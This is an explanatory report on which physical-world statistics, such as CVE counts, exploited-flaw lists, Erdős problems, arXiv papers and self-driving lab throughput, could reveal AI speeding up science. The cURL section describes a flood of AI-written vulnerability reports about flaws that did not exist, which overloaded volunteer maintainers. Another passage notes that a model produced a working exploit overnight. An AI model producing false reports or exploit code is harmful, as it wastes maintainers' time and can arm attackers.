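# Which physical-world statistics would first show that AI is speeding up science

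## What a useful statistic must do, and how to tell a signal from noise

AI-accelerated science is the idea that artificial intelligence raises the rate at which research produces knowledge, treatments and technologies. Scientists use AI systems to search the literature, propose hypotheses, write software, design experiments and analyse results, and in some laboratories software also runs the instruments. It is hard to tell whether this makes science as a whole faster, because nobody keeps an official count of discoveries. Governments, companies and archives do track physical research activity, such as DNA sold, crystal structures deposited and drugs entering trials. If AI is speeding up science, some of those numbers should eventually depart from their past trends.

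### A claim that numbers could refute

Politicians and companies have already put figures on the speed-up they expect. *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, from Senator Heinrich's office, describes a plan to make American science ten times faster by 2030. The director of the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy leads, writes that it should double American research and development productivity over a decade. His statement appears in the department's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), a report on a meeting with university and philanthropy leaders. Kevin Weil of OpenAI has talked of doing the next 25 years of science in five (Buntz, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, 2026). MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects more such forecasts, including an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,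 that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine will happen in five to ten.

These claims differ greatly in size. A count that doubles in ten years grows by about 7% a year, which a generous budget could achieve without AI. A count that rises tenfold between 2025 and 2030 grows by 58% a year, which would be obvious without statistics. Most of the claims also don't specify what should grow. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends that the department name outcomes that Congress can check, and cites the mission's existing goal of delivering nuclear reactors twice as fast.

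Evidence could refute the claim that AI is speeding up science if the claim took roughly this form: by a given year, more items of a specified kind pass a specified stage of research than the earlier trend implied, the excess is larger than ordinary variation can explain, and it would not have appeared without AI. The last condition is usually the hardest to meet. It requires attribution, which means showing that AI caused the excess, and not money, policy or another technique.

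Benchmark scores, the most familiar evidence of AI progress, do not meet any of these conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare AI models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Those three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. All four measure what the models can do, not what people achieve with them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) looked at AI research itself, where benchmark gains ought to be most closely linked to productivity, and still judged it unclear how directly those gains make people more productive once they have to fit the tools into real work.

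*How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains why tests of whether a model can make a new discovery are hard to interpret. Someone has to choose the problems and judge their importance, the answer may already be in the training data, the result depends on how much computing the testers pay for, and human experts may have done part of the work. METR therefore looks for slope changes, which are lasting departures from a series' earlier trend, in public records of what people and machines together have found.

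### From a hunch to a product

Suppose a biologist suspects that blocking a certain enzyme would slow a disease. An AI system proposes two hundred small proteins that might bind to it. So far the only trace is a file on a computer. The biologist orders DNA encoding the forty most promising designs, which adds to a supplier's sales. A technician or a robot makes and tests the proteins, which adds to the number of experiments run. One of them binds well. A colleague works out its three-dimensional structure and deposits it in a public archive, the group writes a paper, and the university files a patent application. Some years later a company submits an investigational new drug application (IND) to the US Food and Drug Administration, as sponsors do before testing a new drug in people. Trials follow, then perhaps approval, sales and some change in how patients fare. An idea for a battery material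 would instead go through synthesis, prototype and factory, and eventually show up in figures on price and performance.

Each stage can be measured with its own statistic. Statistics for the early stages are available soon, but they measure things far removed from what a patient or a customer would notice. Those for the late stages measure what people want from science, but they can take decades to respond. Participants at the Department of Energy's meeting estimated that it takes around 20 years to get from discovery to impact.

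An increase at one stage may not carry through to the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the increase is lost between stages in software development, where every stage leaves an electronic record. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

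| Stage of software work | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

In four app marketplaces, the researchers also found more new apps, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. They attribute the shrinkage to human work in the later stages, such as review, for which extra code is a poor substitute. Judging by lines of code alone would have overstated the increase in releases by a factor of thirteen. Software is the most advanced application of generative AI so far, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields, so the pattern matters more here than the exact multiples.

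DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, lists what would limit research if reasoning became nearly free, including time on particle accelerators, the capacity to synthesise materials, telescope schedules, and the judgement to pick the few proposals, out of thousands of plausible ones, that deserve these resources. Mathematics and parts of computer science avoid most of these limits because search and checking both happen inside a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly forecasts that disciplines will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can overcome the validation bottleneck, with formal and theoretical fields ahead at first. If that is right, a physical-world statistic that stays flat in 2026 is only weak evidence that AI has changed nothing in the earlier stages of research.

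### What to ask of a count

A useful statistic must be visible to outsiders. Many of the earliest signs are probably in private records, such as a supplier's order volumes or a drug company's list of failed compounds. METR raises the possibility that AI companies are likewise finding better algorithms at a growing rate without disclosing them. A company can also publish a voluntary figure while it looks good and stop when it doesn't, so a mediocre count published on a fixed schedule is often more useful than a good one published only when its owner chooses.

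A useful statistic should appear often and with little lag, the time between a change in research and its appearance in a published statistic. Part of the lag comes from the research itself, which takes years to reach the later stages, and part comes from the publisher's paperwork. Dates can also mislead. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, warns visitors that the day a problem's status changes on the site is not the day someone solved it, which may be decades earlier. Plotting those dates could produce a reporting artefact, a movement that comes from how people collect a statistic and not from what it counts. A cleared backlog, a new form or a change of definition can also produce one.

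A statistic's noise is the year-to-year variation that has nothing to do with the change one is looking for. It determines the smallest speed-up that the statistic could show, which the detection rule below calculates.

Interest rates, public budgets, epidemics and new instruments also push research counts up and down. Even inside one organisation, the causes are hard to separate. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's report of a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but adds that a larger supply of computing may explain part of the trend. DeBardeleben also cites a community-run table of the largest known networks of certain kinds, with 126 entries. Contributors replaced records 192 times between January and early October 2026, a burst that coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search. But earlier reporting was incomplete, and the coincidence does not prove that AI caused the rise.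 In such cases, it can help to compare the series with a similar one that AI has hardly affected. If both rise by the same amount, AI is probably not the reason.

A useful statistic must be hard to inflate, and the number of papers published is the standard example of one that isn't. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes at least five ways of measuring research productivity and reports that they do not rise and fall together. It cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before journal review) in which output per researcher rose by between 24% and 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. Measures of novelty show no comparable gain.

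Even the rise in the number of papers depends on how one counts them. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined two decades of records from arXiv, a large preprint site, and found that the number of papers in the artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while most other categories had accelerated slightly if at all. Researchers who had posted there before 2020 were named on clearly more papers each year. When Brand split the credit for each paper among its authors, output per researcher was nearly flat, because teams had grown.

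Several measures proposed in policy documents could improve without science speeding up. OpenAI's *Speeding Up Science (with link)* suggests tracking patents that involve AI, publications about AI, and the number of researchers per "quantifiable" discovery, such as a new compound. AI makes patents and papers easier to draft, so both counts could rise with no change in the laboratory, and a new compound counts as a discovery whether or not anyone has a use for it. Counts of physical items are harder to inflate because somebody must pay for a synthetic gene or a clinical trial, and few people would buy either to improve a statistic. But a laboratory can still inflate its count of experiments by treating each of the 96 wells on a plastic plate as a separate one.

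### Throughput, duration and stock

"Faster" can mean that more items pass a stage of research each year (higher throughput) or that each item passes more quickly (shorter duration). Many published figures instead measure the stock, the number of items in a stage at one moment, such as a consultancy's count of drugs now in Phase II, the middle stage of human trials.

Little's law, a theorem from the study of queues, ties the three together:

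stock = entries per year × years spent inside

If 1,000 drugs a year enter a stage and each stays for 2 years, the stock is 2,000. If each stays for 2.5 years, the stock is 2,500, even though no more drugs enter each year. A record number of drugs in Phase II may therefore mean that companies are starting more trials, as headlines about a "growing pipeline" usually imply, or that trials have become slower.

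The law holds for long-run averages in a steady system, but if AI mattered, the system would no longer be steady. Suppose entries jump from 1,000 to 1,500 drugs a year while the stay remains 2 years. The stock grows by 500 a year until it reaches 3,000, and the number of drugs leaving the stage each year doesn't change for the first two years. Now suppose instead that entries remain at 1,000 a year and the stay drops from 2 years to 1. The drugs that have already been inside for more than a year all leave at once, so 2,000 leave in the first year, and then the number falls back to 1,000 a year. An analyst who mistook this one-time burst for a new trend would forecast twice as many drugs a year as will leave in later years.

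The first mission under the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* concerns drug research. *Why cross-sector collaboration in AI is the key to unlocking new medicines*, from the British pharmaceutical industry's trade body, the ABPI, quotes the mission's target of "trials-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030". The target is for speed, so British laboratories could meet it without sending more drugs into trials, and we could not use a yearly count of new trials to check whether they had.

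### Amdahl's law

A second piece of arithmetic limits how far duration can fall. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, presented the argument in 1967 for computers, but it applies to any sequence of tasks. If a fraction p of a project's time becomes k times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If reading and data analysis take up 5% of a project's time and AI does them 100 times faster, the project takes 0.95 + 0.0005 = 0.9505 of its former time, so it runs about 1.05 times as fast. On a four-year project, that saves about ten weeks. An infinitely fast AI would save less than a day more, because the other 95% of the work would still take as long.

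The formula also shows how much of a project a tool must take over to reach a given speedup. A tool that is 100 times faster has to take over about half of a project's time to double the project's speed, and 91% to make it ten times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this reasoning to Amodei's forecast. If 90% of scientific labour is routine work that AI can speed up without limit, and 10% is a chain of insights that must come one after another, the maximum speedup is tenfold. That would fit a century of biology into ten years. Fitting it into five would require the serial part to shrink to 5%. The 90% is assumed rather than measured, and the maximum speedup depends heavily on it.

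Amdahl's law limits how much faster a single project can finish if its content stays fixed. It doesn't limit how many projects can run at once, so AI could increase the number completed by freeing people to start more of them. AI could also help researchers choose better projects, so that fewer fail at the end. Researchers disagree about how much slow stages will hold science back once both effects are taken into account. When reading a statistic, the law is mostly useful for setting expectations. Even if AI makes desk work much faster, the time from idea to result might fall by only a few per cent, and few yearly series could reveal a change that small.

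### A detection rule

How large would a change have to be? For a series with no trend, statisticians have a standard answer. Take n past years and compute their average and their standard deviation s, which is roughly the typical distance of a year from that average. A new year stands out if it differs from the average by more than

t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the root accounts for scatter in the new year's value, and the 1/n accounts for error in the average, which is based on only n observations. The multiplier t comes from Student's distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are heavier than the normal curve's to allow for estimating s from so few years.

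Take ten invented years that average 100, with s = 10. For ten observations and the usual 95% standard, t is 2.26, and the rule gives 2.26 × 10 × 1.049 = 23.7. A new year must reach about 124 before it counts as a signal. If nothing had changed, a year that high would turn up about once in 40. The 24% is the minimum detectable change, the smallest rise in one new observation that past noise would rarely produce. It depends far more on the noise than on the length of the record:

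| Noise (s, as % of the average) | 5 past years | 10 past years | 20 past years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 24% | 21% |
| 20% | 61% | 47% | 43% |

To be detected reliably, a rise must be larger than the table implies. If AI lifted the invented series by 24%, noise would push the new year's figure below the threshold about half the time, and an observer would miss the change. To have an 80% chance of being detected in a single year, the true rise would have to be about a third.

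Averaging over more new years lowers the threshold. If the observer averages m new years, the 1 under the root becomes 1/m. With three new years instead of one, the threshold for the invented series drops from 24% to 15%, but the observer has to wait two more years.

The political targets would change this series at very different speeds. If the count were otherwise flat, growth of 7% a year, which would double it in a decade, would not take it past 124 until the fourth year, while the tenfold target would do so in the first.

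### Trends, linked years and revisions

Few research statistics are flat. If a series has been growing for years, another record is expected, so the new year should be compared with the continuation of the trend. The analyst fits a line to the past years, measures the scatter around it, and checks whether the new year lies unusually far above it. If the growth is a steady percentage, the analyst fits the line to the logarithms of the values. The margin for calling a year unusual is wider than for a flat series, because the slope is also uncertain and the new year lies beyond the end of the data. With ten past years and a scatter of 10 around the line, the margin is about 28 instead of about 24.

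The choice of curve can matter as much as the formula. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of its series and ranked them by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Several accelerating curves did about equally well, so Epoch AI could report that progress had sped up but could not give a precise growth rate. For the one series that showed no acceleration, it had only about a year of data from before the suspected break, and it cautions that such a short record limits the power to detect a break.

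The rule also treats each year as independent, but in research, neighbouring years are correlated. A five-year grant programme, for example, raises the figures for all five years. When the correlation between one year and the next is 0.5, ten years of data give an estimate of the average only about as precise as four independent years would. Two high years in a row are then weaker evidence than they look, because a high first year makes a high second year more likely.

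Registries and statistical offices often publish a year's figure before all the records are in, and the figure rises as the rest arrive. If the first release usually captures 90% of the final total, a year that will end at 124 first appears as about 112, which will look normal beside completed years. It is safer to compare first releases with earlier first releases. If nobody has kept those, the margin must also include the uncertainty of the revision.

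### False alarms from watching many series

A threshold that noise crosses once in 40 years is strict only when applied to a single series. Someone who follows 20 independent series, none of which has changed, has a 40% chance of seeing at least one cross it in any given year. With 100 series the chance is 92%, and the news will report only any that cross.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the risk of any false alarm among 20 series at the original one in 40, each series needs a multiplier of about 4.1 instead of 2.26, and the invented series would have to pass about 143 instead of 124. A stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect, and many physical counts already have little sensitivity. A remedy that loses less sensitivity is to name the series and the expected date of the break in advance, and then to report every result. METR marks January 2026 as the candidate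 break in its analysis and prints the series that stayed flat alongside those that rose sharply.

Research statistics are rarely independent of one another. When capital is cheap, biotechnology companies order more DNA, hire more contract laboratories and start more trials, all within a couple of years. Three rising series can then amount to a single piece of evidence, and they may reflect cheap capital rather than AI.

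## Software flaws and mathematics: two counts that have already risen

In 2026 the number of newly reported software flaws more than doubled, and so did the monthly number of new papers in at least one branch of mathematics. Finding a flaw takes a computer and a copy of the code, and proving a theorem takes even less equipment. Neither requires waiting for a shipment, a cell culture or a patient. These fields are useful for comparison because they show what an early signal looks like when research involves very little physical work.

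Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR surveyed such counts in August 2026. AI agents collected the data and analyzed it. Cunningham and Rush audited the work but warn that mistakes probably remain. They looked for a change in slope around January 2026 in each public series they could find. They used totals, whether or not anyone had credited AI, because these include work by people who used AI and didn't mention it. They concluded that the discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical discovery somewhat, while improvements to algorithms showed no clear change.

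### Reported flaws

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use. Published vulnerabilities usually receive an identifier in a public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so outsiders can count them almost as they appear. The first four rows of the table use METR's counts. The last row covers all software and comes from KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news article. The fourth column projects each 2026 figure to a full year, assuming the same pace.

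| Software | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 so far | 2026 pace as a multiple of 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data between computers) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 | 1% |
| All software | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 2.3 | not available |

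The number of advisories from Microsoft then rose much further. Dontje (2026) counts 975 in the company's September release and 1,415 in October's, up from an average of about 100 a month before June (*There's only so much code*, a post from Cisco's security research group Talos).

Forecasts made in advance are a better yardstick for the total than a fitted trend, because they include estimates of the likely variation. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected close to 60,000 CVEs in 2026 and gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. The forecast had risen by June, as the title of Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) indicates. At the mid-November pace, the year will end near 112,000. That is far above both central forecasts but just inside the February range, which FIRST had widened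 partly because of emerging technologies.

The evidence that AI contributed to the rise is strong, but its exact share is unknown. At cURL and OpenSSL, flaws credited to AI make up most of the increase. At Microsoft they are a tiny share, though finders often don't mention their tools. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, quoted by KIberblick, thinks AI-assisted search drives most of the growth in the total. But record-keeping practices also affect that total. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organisations clearing their backlogs and a growing number of advisories on GitHub. Jericho (2026), in *what do 2025 cve numbers mean*, adds that the Linux kernel team publishes identifiers in large batches and knowingly includes bugs that may not be vulnerabilities. These practices can't easily explain why the counts at four separately run projects, each with its own rules,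 all rose faster in the same year.

cURL also shows how the meaning of a count can change while people are tracking it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February 2026, after a flood of AI-written reports about problems that did not exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg writes that the project then received just as many reports, but most were accurate. One AI security firm, Aisle, found 35 of the project's published CVEs in about a year, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). By October the maintainers were so overloaded that they moved all but the most serious reports into a public tracker, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

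cURL's maintainers also began to raise the standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities. They confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Some of those 36 might have received a CVE under the old standard. If cURL's count falls in 2027, the new standard will be one reason.

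### Exploited flaws

A reported flaw matters mainly if attackers use it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws with evidence of real attacks, and in August METR found that this list was growing much more slowly than the register. In October, Dontje put the year-on-year growth at 105% for all CVEs and 37% for the exploited ones. Attackers had used three of Microsoft's 975 September flaws and one of the 1,415 in October, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

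By late November the gap had narrowed. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the list by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 in the same period of 2025. Four fifths of the increase came after July. CISA added 172 flaws from January to July, up from 152 a year earlier, and 152 from August to 27 November, up from 72.

The detection rule helps to date the change. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month* and KBY Technologies together cover all twelve months of 2025, which averaged 20.4 additions with a standard deviation of 6.8. A month in 2026 therefore had to exceed about 36 additions to stand out. No month through August did, but September reached 43. October was almost exactly at the threshold, and November had 42 with three days left.

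Some delay is natural, because CISA adds a flaw only once it has evidence of an attack, which may come months after the flaw is published. The autumn of 2025 was also unusually quiet, so comparing against it makes the rise look larger. The monthly pace since August is almost 60% higher than in the first seven months of 2026.

VulnCheck keeps a longer list than CISA, and its figures differ on whether exploited flaws are growing as fast as CVEs. METR quotes its finding that exploited flaws grew by 10% in the first half of 2026 while CVEs grew by 45%. By November, according to KIberblick, VulnCheck was describing the exploited share as stable at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws. If the share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. Both findings could be true if attackers caught up in the second half of the year.

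It is unclear from severity ratings whether the extra flaws are mostly trivial. METR found that the more serious categories had generally accelerated less. But *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google figures in which high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. They grew faster than the total, though they still made up only 3% of it.

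Even a complete record of attacks would be an imperfect measure of the importance of new flaws. Talos points out that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that they reuse the same ones against many victims. The number of flaws they use could therefore level off even if every new flaw were dangerous.

### Open problems

The mathematical equivalent of the exploited list is a collection of problems that somebody judged important before any AI tried them. Nobody could have chosen these problems to make a model look good, but such lists are short. METR found that people had used AI to solve three problems from five well-known lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

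Ben Green's list of 100 open problems shows how weak the evidence is. It had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. METR found three more by mid-August 2026, but one settles only half of a problem and one is not credited to AI. If solutions arrive at random at the old rate, about 1.2 would be expected in that time, and chance alone would produce three or more in about 11% of cases. Green had not yet marked any of the three as solved, so the list itself showed no change.

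Thomas Bloom's list has enough Erdős problems for a proper time series, but, as Bloom warns, their dates are poor. METR dated each solution by the publication year of the paper cited for it, which is only a rough guide. The series rises in 2026, along with a burst of solutions credited to AI, but it also rises in 2024, which METR cannot explain well. In April 2026 Bloom named the ten Erdős problems he considered most important, including the unit distance conjecture, which was resolved shortly afterwards.

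The biggest result came after METR had compiled its tallies. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

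The hypothesis is on David Hilbert's list of 1900, Stephen Smale's list of 1998 and the list of seven Millennium Prize Problems from 2000. METR had called Hilbert's list and the Millennium list too sparse to show a trend, and they still are. The Millennium list had one solution in its first 26 years, so at the old rate any given year had about a 4% chance of bringing another, which is above the 2.5% that the detection rule allows. Combining the lists would be worse, because the same proof would count three times. The case that AI mattered here rests on how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, which a count can't show.

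### Papers

Paper counts are much larger and change much sooner. New arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, averaged 368 a month in 2025. METR counted 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July. Submissions in other branches of mathematics grew by very different amounts. METR treats these figures as a starting point, not a measure of discoveries.

The number of papers is the number of results multiplied by the number of papers per result. When writing up a result took weeks, authors had a reason to combine small findings and leave the weakest ones unpublished. If AI drafts the text in an afternoon, that reason largely disappears, and the number of papers can double while the number of results stays the same. The arXiv count would rise by the same amount if AI had instead helped to prove twice as many theorems.

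Even when researchers who use AI publish more, science as a whole may not study a wider range of topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for those that used AI methods. Scientists who used them published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how far a sample of them spread. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than the rest. They attribute the narrowing to researchers being drawn to topics with plenty of data.

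The study mostly covers older machine learning, excludes mathematics and computer science, and covers AI as a research method rather than a writing tool. Part of the threefold difference may also come from which scientists adopt AI, although the advantage persisted among those with similar early careers.

Evidence on AI as a writing aid is newer and thinner. The large preprint analysis that Castellacci and colleagues cite found more output per researcher without a comparable gain in novelty. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) mentions a similar pattern in applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where proposals written with AI help won funding more often but resembled earlier research more closely. If reviewers reward such proposals, the number of funded projects is no more reliable a sign of faster science than the number of papers.

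Ding and colleagues' own results are more favourable to AI as a research method. They compared over a million publications from 2004 to 2024 and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they define as being both novel and highly cited. So an increase in papers may well include more good ones. Confirming this requires assessing the papers, which takes years if the assessment relies on citations.

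### Why the rise was uneven

Algorithms can also be improved entirely on a computer, yet METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven data series on algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became only 0.6% faster in its 2025 release, compared with 13.1% the year before. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the progress. METR finds the lack of clear acceleration puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple, cheap AI method set new records on all five optimisation problems they tried.

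One of METR's four candidate explanations for the difference between fields is spending. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of its model Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, and fear of AI-equipped attackers may also have increased spending on conventional searches. With enough money, expertise matters less. Engineers at Anthropic without security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a working attack in the morning. But money can't be the whole explanation, because people have also used a great deal of computing on the training contest with few results, as the AI researcher Jerry Tworek says in a comment METR quotes.

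The models may be better at some kinds of search than at others, either because developers trained them more heavily on those tasks or because the problems suit them. Secrecy may also hide some gains. Google DeepMind disclosed in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that calculation took up about 5% of the training time. Companies have little reason to publish most gains of this kind, and one this small would barely show up in a public record. Poor records may hide an acceleration too, since a count that misses many discoveries will rise less than the actual number.

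The signal was clearest where results were easy to check, developers and donors spent heavily on the search, and public registers logged the results quickly. A flaw report, for example, can include a small program that triggers the fault. The chess engine Stockfish also has easy checks and a prompt log, with 20,000 test games for every new version, but its progress didn't change, so those two conditions are not sufficient. Physical research rarely meets all three. A tenfold rise in reported flaws needs more computing and exhausts some volunteers, while a tenfold rise in clinical trials would need roughly ten times as many patients.

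The fields with good counts are also unrepresentative. METR notes that a single number for progress usually exists only where results are easy to check, which is where one would expect AI to do best. METR's baseline for physical technologies, a set of cost curves, ends in 2013.

Also, only some of the checking is easy. A computer can confirm that a program crashes or that a proof is valid, but cURL's maintainers still need hours or days to decide whether a flaw could hurt anyone. Similarly, a laboratory machine can confirm that a new compound exists long before anybody knows whether it is useful.

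The surge in flaws may also be temporary. Dontje argues that AI is working through decades of old code and that discoveries will decline once it has finished. Hinton describes a precedent in format string flaws, a class of mistakes that researchers first recognised in 2000. They found more of them every year until 2005, and then fewer and fewer. Laboratories also have backlogs, such as unanalysed samples and measurements. If AI clears those first, a physical count could jump and then fall back, even if laboratories kept starting new work at the same rate.

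## Experiments run by automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. The search for software flaws sped up once AI agents could work in a similar way, proposing a test, running it and learning from the result without waiting for a person. If AI is speeding up physical research, the number of experiments run by self-driving laboratories should be among the first things to rise. But nobody appears to publish a regular total for a country or for the world. Outsiders have only the figures that individual laboratories choose to release, which measure very different things.

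### How the loop works

Suppose a laboratory wants the brightest possible nanocrystal, a speck of material that glows, and can vary the temperature and the amounts of two ingredients. Its software uses a statistical model to predict the brightness of every combination, with a margin of error for each. Many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation to pick the next experiment. A common version of this method calculates the average improvement each untested combination would bring over the best result so far, counting a worse result as no improvement.

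Suppose the best crystal so far scores 70. The model predicts 72 for combination A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 65 for combination B, with a standard deviation of 15. A would raise the record by 2.0 points on average and B by 3.8, so the software tries B. B will probably score below 70, but it might beat the record by far more than A can.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the rest of the cycle, which is mostly physical. Software turns the choice into instructions for the machines. Robots measure out the ingredients, mix and heat them, and carry the product to an instrument. Software then analyses the measurement and updates the model, and the cycle starts again.

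People still decide what the software may do. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an AI agent searched for the best oxidant for a chemical reaction. It chose the order of the measurements and detected failed sample transfers, but a researcher had to approve the campaign first, and laboratory software checked every request. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes self-driving laboratories from robotic ones that repeat a fixed protocol, and describes recovery from faults as still immature.

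Whether a laboratory is self-driving or only robotic affects how much of its output can be attributed to AI. A fixed protocol can produce as many experiments as an adaptive one, and a laboratory can double its count by doubling its number of robots, even if AI chooses none of the experiments.

### Runs per day, with and without help

A laboratory can report what its machines did or what they could do if nothing went wrong. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) reports both for ScatterLab, a nanoparticle system, using metrics that Volk and Abolhasani had proposed for the field. The daily rates in the table follow from the times per sample.

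| ScatterLab | Demonstrated | Theoretical |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sample | 44 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Samples per day at that pace | 33 | 85 |
| Samples in a row without human help | 7 | about 500 |
| Samples in a row with human help | 56 | no limit |

Making seven samples at 44 minutes each takes about five hours. The theoretical figure of 500 is the number that would fill a ten-litre waste container. ScatterLab's builders installed it only briefly at a synchrotron, a shared source of intense X-rays, and had little time to refine it, so the gap between seven and 500 may be wider than usual. Still, someone could truthfully advertise a capacity of 85 samples a day for a machine that had never made more than seven without human help.

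"Without human help" is also open to interpretation. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes one arrangement in laboratories that work around the clock. A laboratory that keeps running because a student restarts a robot from home at night is still getting human help.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the figures comparable. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) proposes three metrics and a cheap shared task, in which a robot mixes dyes to match a target colour. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that laboratories reporting throughput also report how long a batch takes, how many devices work in parallel, and the cost of failed attempts and retries. It also advises against dividing one laboratory's throughput by another's when their workloads differ. *Agentic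 AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) proposes measuring the cost or time needed to reach a stated target instead, which is closer to what a customer of research would want to know.

### Experiments needed to reach a target

Choosing experiments well should reduce the number that a laboratory needs. The usual measure is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by a reference method ÷ experiments needed by the algorithm

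If random choice takes 120 experiments to find a material of a given quality and the algorithm takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 benchmarks of various kinds from 42 studies and found a median acceleration factor of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100.

A factor of 6 is usually measured against random choice, a method few scientists would use, so it doesn't mean that science goes six times faster. Of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, only 7 come from new physical experiments, in two sets. The other 26 come from replaying old data or running a computer model. The list includes one comparison between an optimiser and human experts. In that simulated task with a single variable, the experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser needed 10.

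In a harder comparison that Adesiji and colleagues describe, software and 50 expert chemists tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, with yields 15% higher. The software had overtaken them by the fifteenth, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. An experienced chemist starts with knowledge that the software has to acquire, so the software's advantage depends on how long the search lasts.

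The factor also depends on the target. A laboratory testing the toughness of small structures compared its algorithm with a regular grid of designs. The algorithm needed 18 times fewer experiments to match the best design on the grid. When the target was the best design the algorithm had found, the factor was 56.

For anyone counting experiments, a bigger problem is that a high acceleration factor pushes the count down:

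results per year = experiments per year ÷ experiments per result

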